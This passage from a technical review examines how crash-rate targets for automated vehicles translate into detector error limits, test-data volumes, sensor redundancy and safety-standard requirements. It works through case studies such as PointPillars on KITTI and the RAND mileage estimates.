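In a left turn across traffic, for example, the dangerous behaviour is starting the turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close. Error sequences that could cause this include missing the vehicle for several frames or misplacing it so that it seems to be moving slowly.

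Engineers build the sequences from errors in single frames. One error might be "an object within 20 metres is missed", and a pattern built from it might be "this happens in at least 30% of the frames". Errors that cannot lead to the dangerous behaviour do not count.

Two patterns can overlap, for example when a car meets two hazards at once. Salay and colleagues treat the overlap as a pattern of its own, so that no crash counts twice and the limits simply add up:

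limit on crashes caused by misperception ≥ residual + sum of the limits for all patterns

The residual covers hazards that nobody has listed. Developers can allocate more of the total to the hazards that are hardest to control.

### From a crash to a single frame

Each pattern's limit is a product of three numbers:

crash probability = P(crash, given scenario and pattern) × P(pattern, given scenario) × P(scenario)

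All of this is calculated per frame of driving. The last factor is the exposure, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen frame is the final frame of such a scenario. The multiplication resembles the simpler models of Vaicenavicius and colleagues and of Oboril and colleagues, but Salay and colleagues also require evidence that misperception can cause a crash in the scenario only if the pattern occurs. A team could look for this evidence by simulating many random versions of the scenario and checking that every crash caused by misperception contains the pattern.

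Normally only the middle factor depends on the detector. The template splits that factor by perception conditions, such as lighting or the colour of other vehicles. To find these conditions, Salay and colleagues suggest CV-HAZOP, a method that applies a list of guide words to each part of a computer vision process to identify how it could be disturbed. Weather bureau data and vehicle sales statistics could show how common some of the conditions are.

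The next step down is a formula that converts the error rate for single frames into the probability of a whole sequence of errors. Salay and colleagues call this formula the linking expression, and it can differ between conditions. They argue that position errors caused by rain can be treated as independent of each other, while those caused by the other car's reflective surface will continue for as long as that car is in view.

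At the bottom of the argument is what they call a risk-aware metric: the share of test frames that contain the specified error, measured only on frames from the relevant scenario and condition. (The printed formula counts the frames without the error, but the results are clearly error rates.)

### Why 14 misses

The case study covers one pattern, for a car approaching a stopped car. The operational design domain, taken from the KITTI data set, is daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city. The approaching car travels at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes ten frames a second. The car's comfortable braking rate is 2.01 m/s² and its maximum is 2.86 m/s².

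In normal operation, the automated car brakes comfortably and stops 4 metres behind the stopped car. From 40 km/h, it has to start braking 34.7 metres away and takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop. If the system no longer detects the stopped car at some point during braking, it stops braking and may accelerate. Once it detects the stopped car again, it has to brake harder to make up for the lost braking time.

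Salay and colleagues used equations of motion and simulation to find the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. Their figures imply that the approaching car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s by then. It accelerates to 9.4 m/s during the interruption and ends up 15.5 metres from the stopped car, needing almost all of that distance to stop.

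At ten frames a second, the interruption lasts five frames. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 5 + 9 = 14 times. The pattern is therefore 14 or more misses, in any order, among at most 55 frames.

Allowing the misses to occur in any order is cautious, because two separate groups of nine misses would satisfy the definition even though the tracker would bridge most of the misses in each group. Salay and colleagues also assume that the pattern always ends in a crash.

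The number 14 depends on the car as well as the detector. With the same formulas, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² could tolerate an interruption of about 0.93 seconds, which raises the number to 19. The tracker's nine frames help only if the tracker is already following the stopped car. If a van hides the stopped car until late in the approach, as few as five misses could be enough.

### The numbers for PointPillars

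*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that divides the ground into a grid of squares, each 16 cm wide. A small network summarises the lidar points above each square, and a second network processes the grid like an image and draws boxes around the objects. On KITTI's test set, the detector had an average precision of 86.1% for cars of moderate difficulty, with the boxes evaluated in a top-down view.

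That score covers cars anywhere in view and all confidence thresholds. Salay and colleagues needed to know only how often the detector misses the car directly ahead. They selected the KITTI frames that contain such a car and separated the crowded scenes, which they defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. To each measured miss rate m from N frames, they added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence:

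upper bound = m + 2.58 × √(m × (1 − m) / N)

The linking expression treats the misses as independent. For a miss rate p, the probability of the pattern is then at most

sum from i = 14 to 55 of C(55, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
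| Bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to 0.0000998, so the pattern occurs in at most about one encounter in 10,000. (The two shares exceed 100% together because each includes its own margin.)

For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. At 40 km/h the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022. The final bound is

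1 × 0.0000998 × 0.0022 = 0.00000022, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame

### Three misses in 67 frames

Crowded scenes account for 89% of this bound, although they make up only about 4% of driving. Salay and colleagues had expected the detector to miss more cars in crowded scenes, but the measured miss rate was slightly lower there. The bound for crowded scenes is high because the sample has only 67 frames, which makes the margin larger than the measured miss rate.

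Without the margins, the pattern's probability would be about 0.0000006, some 170 times lower, and crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of it. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate of 4.5%, the final bound would have been about nine times lower for the same detector. A developer could therefore improve the argument faster by labelling more crowded scenes than by retraining the detector.

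The margin for crowded scenes is also too small. The 4.5% miss rate comes from three misses in 67 frames, which are too few for the margin formula to be reliable. The upper end of an exact 99% interval is about 15% instead of 11%, which would raise the final bound about 16-fold.

### Crashes per hour and per mile

Salay and colleagues leave the result as a probability per frame, which is hard to compare with other figures. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound corresponds to 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in about 126 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 km, or about 320 crashes per million miles.

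The sample system claim of Bloomfield and colleagues allowed 89 crashes per million miles, compared with their figures of 2 and 4.7 for human drivers. The case study's bound for a single hazard is far above all three rates. Several inputs to the bound are deliberately pessimistic, so it does not show that a car with PointPillars would crash this often. However, 1,546 test frames and this chain of reasoning are not enough to support even the lenient sample claim.

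A developer can also work from a target down to a module criterion. Suppose the target for this hazard is two crashes per million miles. With a stopped car every 500 metres, the automated car meets about 3.2 million of them in a million miles, so the pattern may occur in at most one encounter in 1.6 million. Under the linking expression, a detector that misses the car ahead in 5.2% of frames would meet this target. Such a lenient criterion depends almost entirely on the misses being independent.

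### If the detector keeps missing the same car

The case study offers no evidence that misses are independent from frame to frame, because its test scored single frames. The table applies other assumptions to the same bounds on the miss rate. Only the first row comes from Salay and colleagues.

| How misses occur | Bound on the pattern, per encounter | Equivalent distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|
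| Independently in each frame | 0.0001 | 5,000 km |
| In every frame of an encounter or in none | 0.07 | 7 km |
| In the worst possible arrangement, always exactly 14 per encounter | 0.27 | 2 km |

If the detector misses each stopped car either throughout the approach or not at all, the probability of the pattern equals the miss rate, and the bound rises about 700-fold, to 5.5 crashes an hour. To meet the target of two crashes per million miles, the detector could then miss at most 0.00006% of stopped cars, instead of 5.2% of frames.

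Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that independence is appropriate for "typical" cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, which the template does not yet allow.

A small number of unusual cars would change the result. If one in 1,000 stopped cars was invisible to the detector, perhaps because of an odd shape or a load on the back, those cars alone would add 0.001 to the probability of the pattern, which is ten times the published bound. The measured miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than its margin of error.

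Counting misses in any order does offset part of the problem, because it makes the published bound much too high for a detector whose misses are independent. Even at the upper bounds in the table of results, such a detector would miss the car 14 times in a row only about once in 16 trillion encounters. Practically all the real risk therefore comes from misses that persist. The linking expression leaves those out, so the published bound may be much too low for a detector that cannot recognise certain cars.

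*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the template and the stopped-car scenario for YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, with images from the BDD100K driving data set. The method sorted the images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and image quality, then excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable, such as clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. In the remaining eight, the bound on the miss rate was still 23%.

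The paper repeats that a crash takes nine misses plus five more, but its calculation treats every miss as a crash. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour, which is about 2,300 times the bound for PointPillars. The higher miss rate explains only a factor of 3.3, and the missing linking expression explains the remaining factor of 700. Two teams can fill in the same template for the same hazard and get results that depend mostly on how they treated successive frames.

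### Traceable metrics

Even so, the template gives a better reason for choosing a metric than the benchmarks do. A team can trace each miss rate to a particular kind of crash and calculate how much the crash limit would change if the detector improved. Disagreements also become specific, because a critic who doubts the exposure figure can replace 500 metres with another distance and recalculate the crash limit.

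After retraining the detector in the case study, a team would have to replace only two miss rates. Changing the brakes or the tracker affects more of the argument, because the number 14 no longer holds. The template does not cover end-to-end models that pass no object list to the planner.

### Hazards that are not on the list

The case study covers only misses. Salay and colleagues note that the automated car might also stop braking because it places the stopped car outside its own lane or registers it as moving. They assume neither happens once the detector has found the stopped car. False alarms, which could make the automated car brake suddenly in traffic, would need their own patterns.

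The template's only type of harm is a crash, so hitting the stopped car at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 40 km/h. Salay and colleagues suggest repeating the whole argument for each level of severity. The patterns might differ between severity levels, since fewer misses are enough to cause a serious crash when the other vehicle is approaching fast.

A complete argument would need a pattern for every hazard that misperception can cause, and a residual figure for any hazards the list of patterns misses. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. These scenarios cover 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the residual.

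As Salay and colleagues point out, that figure describes human drivers. Using it assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation, which is doubtful, especially for perception errors. A human driver would probably avoid an unusually shaped lorry stopped in clear view, but a detector might fail to recognise it. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so a developer would have to convert it into a rate before adding it to the other limits.

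The case study gives no value for the residual. Its calculation ends with "residual + 2.2 × 10⁻⁷", so the published result bounds crashes into stopped cars but not the total number of crashes caused by misperception.

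## How much test data the claims need

The stopped-car case study combined 1,546 test frames with a long chain of assumptions. A developer could avoid most of those assumptions by letting the finished vehicle drive and counting its crashes. This needs no argument linking perception metrics to system safety, and the count includes crashes caused by hazards that nobody has listed, but it takes a lot of driving.

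### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a vehicle fails with probability p in each trial, for example in each kilometre, and the trials are independent. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the failure probability is below p, a team has to continue until a spotless record would be very unlikely for a vehicle that fails with probability p or more. If α is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion, the condition is

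(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this becomes

n ≥ −ln(α) / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the test must be three times as long as the average distance between failures it is meant to prove. At 99.99% confidence, the factor is 9.2.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) apply this rule to Germany in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?* In 2019, German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion km, or one per 250 million km. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 750 million km without a death.

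A vehicle that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If it is twice as safe, it has a 22% chance of completing the 750 million km without a death, and if it is ten times as safe, the chance is 74%. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to nearly 1.2 billion km. The distance count also starts again when developers retrain the perception model.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

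The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. It uses US rates for human drivers and assumes 100 automated cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. All the results in the table are for 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
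|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

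The first row is the zero-failure rule. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events, so the 8.8 billion miles would include about 96 deaths. For the third row, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the car's rate. The figure 1.645 sets the confidence, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. During the 11 billion miles, the automated cars would kill about 99 people, compared with 124 for human drivers. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so a car only 5% better than humans would need 215 billion miles.

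Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because the calculations assume that the human fatality rate is known and fixed. The rate actually fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

A larger fleet can drive the same required distance in less time. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculates that 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a fleet of that size is already a form of deployment, and it would expose people to the risk before anyone had measured it. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and later fleets have driven far more.

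Counting crashes instead of deaths makes the test much shorter. Bishop (2016) estimated that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, and argued that seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. The estimate comes from *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, which Bishop posted to a mailing list for safety engineers in reply to the RAND report.

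That argument is reasonable for people inside the car but weaker for pedestrians, who have no airbags to protect them. The US rates for human drivers imply one death per 174 reported crashes. A driver who sees a pedestrian late usually still brakes, but a car that never detects the pedestrian may hit them at full speed. Automated cars could therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers but a larger share of fatal ones. A million miles of driving would be too little to show this.

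### Trillions of labelled frames

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how many labelled images a team would need to test the perception system alone to this standard. They gave each factor a low and a high value.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Road statistics, with an ad hoc factor of 10 for the high value |
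| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Ad hoc |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 | 9.2 | Zero-failure rule |
| How much safer than humans the car should be | 10 times | 100 times | Ad hoc |
| Share of the allowed risk reserved for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Ad hoc |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | Product of the above |

The high estimate is about 15,000 times the low one. Statistical confidence accounts for a factor of three, and the ad hoc choices account for the remaining factor of 5,000. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research and public debate on several of the values. They chose the safety factor of 10 to 100 because they assumed people will tolerate far fewer deaths from machines than from human drivers. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about four from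 lightning.

Labelling one frame every metre instead of every 10 metres multiplies the number of frames by ten, but the recordings still cover the same distance, which is 15 billion km in the low estimate.

At €0.78 to €22.50 per frame, labelling would cost between €1.16 trillion and €518,000 trillion. (The upper figure is from the paper's table; its text says €51,800 trillion.) Germany's economic output in 2019 was €3.5 trillion. Using injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed by a factor of roughly 100.

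Even with the labels, a team could not apply the zero-failure rule directly, because it would first have to decide which errors would have killed someone. In the stopped-car case study, PointPillars missed the car ahead in about one frame in 20, and most of those misses would have been harmless. Separating the fatal errors from the harmless ones again requires a linking argument. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct proof is largely infeasible, but they accept indirect evidence if developers carefully check its assumptions. The modular calculation by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, with its 15,922 test frames, is an example of such evidence.

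### What two independent channels would save

Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Suppose a car has two perception channels, for example a camera and a lidar with separate software, and either can trigger the brakes. The car fails to react only if both channels miss the obstacle. If they fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². To meet a target t for the whole car, each channel therefore needs only

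p ≤ √t

For a target of one failure in 100 million cases, each of the two channels may fail once in 10,000 cases. Testing the car directly would take 300 million cases without a failure. Testing the channels separately would take about 37,000 cases each, if the team divides the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion equally between them.

In Gottschalk and colleagues' low estimate, two independent channels reduce the 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and three reduce them to 1.5 million. In the high estimate, three channels still need about 2 billion frames. (They calculate these savings per kilometre. A calculation per frame would give even larger ones.)

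This design also lets a false alarm in either channel stop the car. Requiring two of three channels to agree, as BMW does, reduces false alarms, but the car then misses an obstacle if any two channels miss it.

If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the second channel fails in a case where the first one does. The table shows the effect of ρ for two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases.

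| Correlation of failures | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 100 million | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 2,500 times |
| 0.6 | 6 in 100,000 | 6,000 times |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second channel only reduces failures from 10 to 6 in 100,000 cases. For the system to fail no more than once in 100 million cases, each channel could fail no more than about once in 60 million, which is nearly as strict as the limit for a car with a single channel.

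The correlation has to be about as small as p itself before a team can ignore it, and showing this takes a great deal of data. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N cases typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. To show that the correlation is below √t, a team therefore needs about

N = z² / t

cases, where z² is 2.7 to 13.8 for the confidence levels that Gottschalk and colleagues consider. For a target of one in 100 million, that is at least 270 million cases, about as many as in the direct test. Test data alone therefore cannot deliver the saving. The developer also needs a physical or technical reason to believe that the channels fail separately.

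### Correlated errors in image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on simple image-recognition tasks and measured how correlated their errors were. The tasks used EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The researchers varied whether the networks in each pair shared training data, architecture and the method of setting their initial weights.

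When the two networks had all three in common, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 on CIFAR-10. When they differed in all three, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of the reduction came from using separate training data. Changing the architecture made almost no difference, so a developer who buys two networks with different architectures trained on the same images may gain little independence.

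The correlation also depended on the networks' confidence. On the images where they were most confident, it was close to 1, so if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Such errors are particularly troublesome for a redundant system because neither disagreement nor low confidence reveals them.

The researchers then trained groups of five networks on EMNIST with a penalty for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty lowered the mean correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, but it also reduced one network's accuracy to 39%. With ordinary training, each network was right about 92% of the time, but all five were wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on only two or three letters in a million.

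Different views of the same object helped more. In tests on 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits, five networks each saw the digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The mean correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong at once on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

These experiments used small academic tasks, and the networks made errors on 8% to 34% of the images. The correlation between two channels in a real car that each fail once in 10,000 cases could be higher or lower. The results are a good reason not to assume that channels fail independently, but they do not establish the correlation for a real car.

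### Objects that both camera and lidar miss

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares real sensors by running a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) on the same nuScenes scenes. The study records whether both detectors, only one, or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's percentages.

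| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two sensors are clearly more independent than two networks that process the same image, especially at close range. But even within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with 16% of all objects. If the failures of two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases also had a correlation of 0.16, the channels would fail together about 1,600 times as often as they would if they were independent.

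There are reasons to doubt that it would hold. The miss rates are very high, partly because a badly placed box counts as a miss and there is no tracker. Some of the objects both detectors missed were probably hidden from both sensors, and a careful planner should allow for hidden road users anyway. The correlation also varies by class, from 0.31 for pedestrians and bicycles to 0.51 for trucks.

Part of the correlation arises because some objects are hard for both sensors to detect. Distant objects cover few pixels and reflect few laser pulses, and both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points. But the sensors also have partly different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that distance and apparent size affected camera detectors more, while the pedestrian's speed and other attributes mattered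 more for lidar detectors.

Two channels can fail together much more often when the same conditions are difficult for both. Suppose neither channel ever fails in good visibility, but in dense fog each fails independently in one case out of ten. If one case in 1,000 involves dense fog, each channel fails once in 10,000 cases overall. Both fail together once in 100,000 cases, which is 1,000 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict. A test in clear weather would find no failures.

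Errors can be linked even within a single camera system. Werling and colleagues found that one system's errors in position and velocity were correlated because it calculates velocity from successive positions. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions the sensors cover rather than by the number of sensors.

Radar could add more independence because it works well in darkness and bad weather, but Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides software that can add 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. Testers could use it to study faults that affect several sensors at once. The paper shows examples of degraded data but does not measure how often the three sensors fail together.

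### When a measured rate applies to new conditions

Even for a single channel, a failure rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another, such as fog, however large the test. The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without any broken component. It calls for developers to examine triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances, such as heavy rain, that can make the vehicle react hazardously.

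Patel and Jung compared clear weather and rain as part of a general test of whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition still meets it in another. Their group of four PointPillars networks reports a car only if at least three find it. The system measures uncertainty either by how much the networks' boxes differ or by their average confidence. The target limits the average share of wrong reports among those the system accepts in a frame.

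The researchers keep the uncertainty cut-off from the first condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong reports in the new condition. The target applies in the new condition if the whole interval is within the limit, and does not apply if the whole interval is above it. If the limit lies inside the interval, the data are inconclusive.

They tested changes of distance, weather and data set at limits from 0.01% to 10%. Of the 240 outcomes, 168 were conclusive when they treated every frame as an independent trial. At a limit of 1%, the clearest failure came from applying a nuScenes cut-off to KITTI. At 10%, cut-offs based on at least one of the two uncertainty measures usually failed after a change to long distance or to rain, but held after the reverse change.

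The nuScenes cut-off failed on KITTI even though box disagreement separated right from wrong reports better there. The networks' boxes agreed more closely on KITTI, for wrong reports as well as right ones. In the test with a 10% limit, the same cut-off let through about 25% of the wrong reports on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes. A threshold can therefore become unreliable when developers retrain a model. The experiment does not show how one detector would perform in a new city, because each data set had its own trained networks.

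Some of the successes had little practical value, because each transferred cut-off that met the 1% limit also rejected at least 71% of the correct reports. A detector can meet any limit on wrong reports by reporting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

Frames from one recording are not independent, however, and when Patel and Jung counted each recording as one trial, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. The zero-failure rule explains why. At a limit of 1%, a team needs at least

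ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 299 recordings

without a wrong report to choose a cut-off, and another 368 to test it, because the test allows only half as much risk of error in each direction. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight, and the KITTI set has 45.

A nuScenes recording lasts about 20 seconds, so 667 of them amount to less than four hours. Finding 667 independent occasions when it rained is harder. Recordings from the same drive share a day and a vehicle, so they may provide less evidence than the same number of independent recordings.

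If each condition is tested separately, the claim does not depend on how often each one occurs. A detector that meets a limit in clear weather and in rain also meets it for any mixture of the two. A team can also record rare conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary driving. Separate testing works only if the rain in the test resembles the rain on the vehicle's roads.

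### Covering every situation

Keeping the results separate also reveals gaps that an average hides. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations and record successes and failures in each. They tried this with YOLOv12, a recent camera-based detector, on images from the BDD100K driving data set.

| Situation | People labelled | People found | Estimated recall |
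|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

Recall is estimated as (found + 1) / (labelled + 2), which avoids extreme values when there is little data. The overall recall comes from nearly 25,000 people, so it looks precise, but it would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points if the detector had missed all 22 people in fog.

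The fog result is uncertain. If the 22 people counted as independent trials, a 95% interval for the recall would run from about 8% to 45%, and even the upper end is well below the average. If several of them appeared in the same image, the evidence would be weaker. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting more data in fog, or keeping the vehicle out of fog until more data is available.

Their method combines the results from each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. The combined recall is the same as the simple average, but the stated uncertainty is about 21 times larger because it includes the poorly tested situations and the uncertainty about how common each one is. The method also depends on assigning each result to the correct situation. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it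 did.

The list of situations can become very long. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a grid of the ways a camera image can deteriorate. Engineers list the causes, such as a scratched lens, low light or a distorting windscreen, and give each a few levels of severity. They then attach a performance requirement to every possible combination. One example builds on Gauerhof and colleagues' rule for pedestrians at a crossing, which the detector would have to meet under every condition the engineers specify.

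Shahbeigi and colleagues sort 22 causes into five groups, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations. Considering each group separately gives 252 situations, and showing a 1% limit in all of them, at 299 recordings each, would take at least 75,000 recordings. But a scratched lens and low light can occur together, and combining all five groups gives about 81 million situations, which would take 24 billion recordings. These counts cover only the condition of the camera, not different roads, road users or weather.

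The paper is a proposal without test results, and it leaves the choice of the most critical situations to future work. In practice, developers have to merge most situations, which is safe only if the detector performs about equally well in all the situations they merge. The BDD100K results would have justified assuming this for clear days and the data set as a whole, but not for fog at dawn.

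## What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards describe how to decide which situations to test and how many errors to accept, and regulators want to see the reasoning behind developers' decisions. The standards are voluntary, but Nolte and colleagues point out that product laws typically require developers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards.

The table compares four standards with the new United Nations rules. All five leave the developer to turn a vehicle-level target into an error limit for perception.

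| Document | Demand on the vehicle | Demand on perception | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rate every hazard that a malfunction could cause | Develop components as strictly as the rating requires | A rating, not an error rate |
| ISO 21448 | Set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk | Find and test the conditions in which perception falls short | Validation targets, which the developer derives |
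| ISO/PAS 8800 | Vehicle requirements must already exist | Set safety requirements for AI components and monitor them | Traceability, with no specific method |
| UL 4600 | Argue in a safety case that the vehicle is acceptably safe | Support the claims with evidence and monitor them | The developer's own argument |
| UN rules | Avoid unreasonable risk | Detect and respond to relevant objects | The manufacturer's safety case |

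### Hazard ratings in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that a person may not survive)
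- exposure, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability)
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control)

Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Hazards below level A get the label QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough. A hazard rated S0 or C0 gets no ASIL. For all others, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

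Suppose a fault makes a car ignore pedestrians in town, with severity S3 and exposure E4. The sum is 8 and the level is B if an attentive driver could easily brake in time (C1), but they rise to 10 and D if nobody is at the controls (C3).

A higher Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in ISO 26262 requires stricter development and testing, but it doesn't specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The standard addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. A neural network that runs as programmed and still fails to recognise a person has not malfunctioned, so such a miss is mostly outside the standard's scope.

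### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

Misses by a detector that has not malfunctioned fall under ISO 21448 instead. A hazard needs further analysis if both its severity and its controllability rating are above zero. (One passage in the paper by Abbaspour and colleagues has "or" instead of "and", which would include hazards that injure nobody.)

The developer then sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for choosing one:

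- The new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
- Its benefits should outweigh the new risks that it introduces.
- The risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system should add very little to people's natural risk of dying.

These principles can lead to different numbers. A car that matches human drivers satisfies the first, but it fails the third if a cheap extra sensor would prevent half of its crashes.

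The developer derives validation targets, measurable goals for tests in simulation, on a track or on the road, from the acceptance criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one collision with a pedestrian at a crossing per 10 million km, and the car passes an occupied crossing every 5 km. That allows one collision per 2 million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6 million encounters without a collision, by the zero-failure rule.

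That is still a target for the vehicle. To derive a limit on missed pedestrians from it, the developer has to know how many consecutive misses lead to a collision and how often misses occur together. The ISCaP template of Salay and colleagues is one way to organise this step.

### A hazard from a component with no rating

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that an AI component labelled QM can still need further safety analysis, because the label covers only malfunctions. Some engineers assume that any component with this label needs no further analysis.

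The example is a driver-assistance system that steers on motorways while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. Perception software checks whether the road is suitable, for instance whether the lane markings are clear. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the system signals that drivers can let go of the wheel when they should be steering.

Under ISO 26262, the researchers labelled this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated the same hazard S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) and C2 (normally controllable), so it needed further analysis. The results differ partly because the first check in ISO 21448 leaves out exposure, so a hazard cannot drop out merely because it is rare. In the ISO 26262 table, a hazard rated S2 and C2 is QM only if its exposure is E1 or E2.

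The example shows that a QM component can contribute to a hazard, but not that the risk is unacceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that their preliminary risk estimate exceeded the acceptance criterion, so they added a requirement for several kinds of sensing to keep the system on suitable roads. Whether real systems need this requirement depends on how often the software accepts the wrong road and how drivers then react, neither of which the researchers measured.

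### AI-specific and open-world risk

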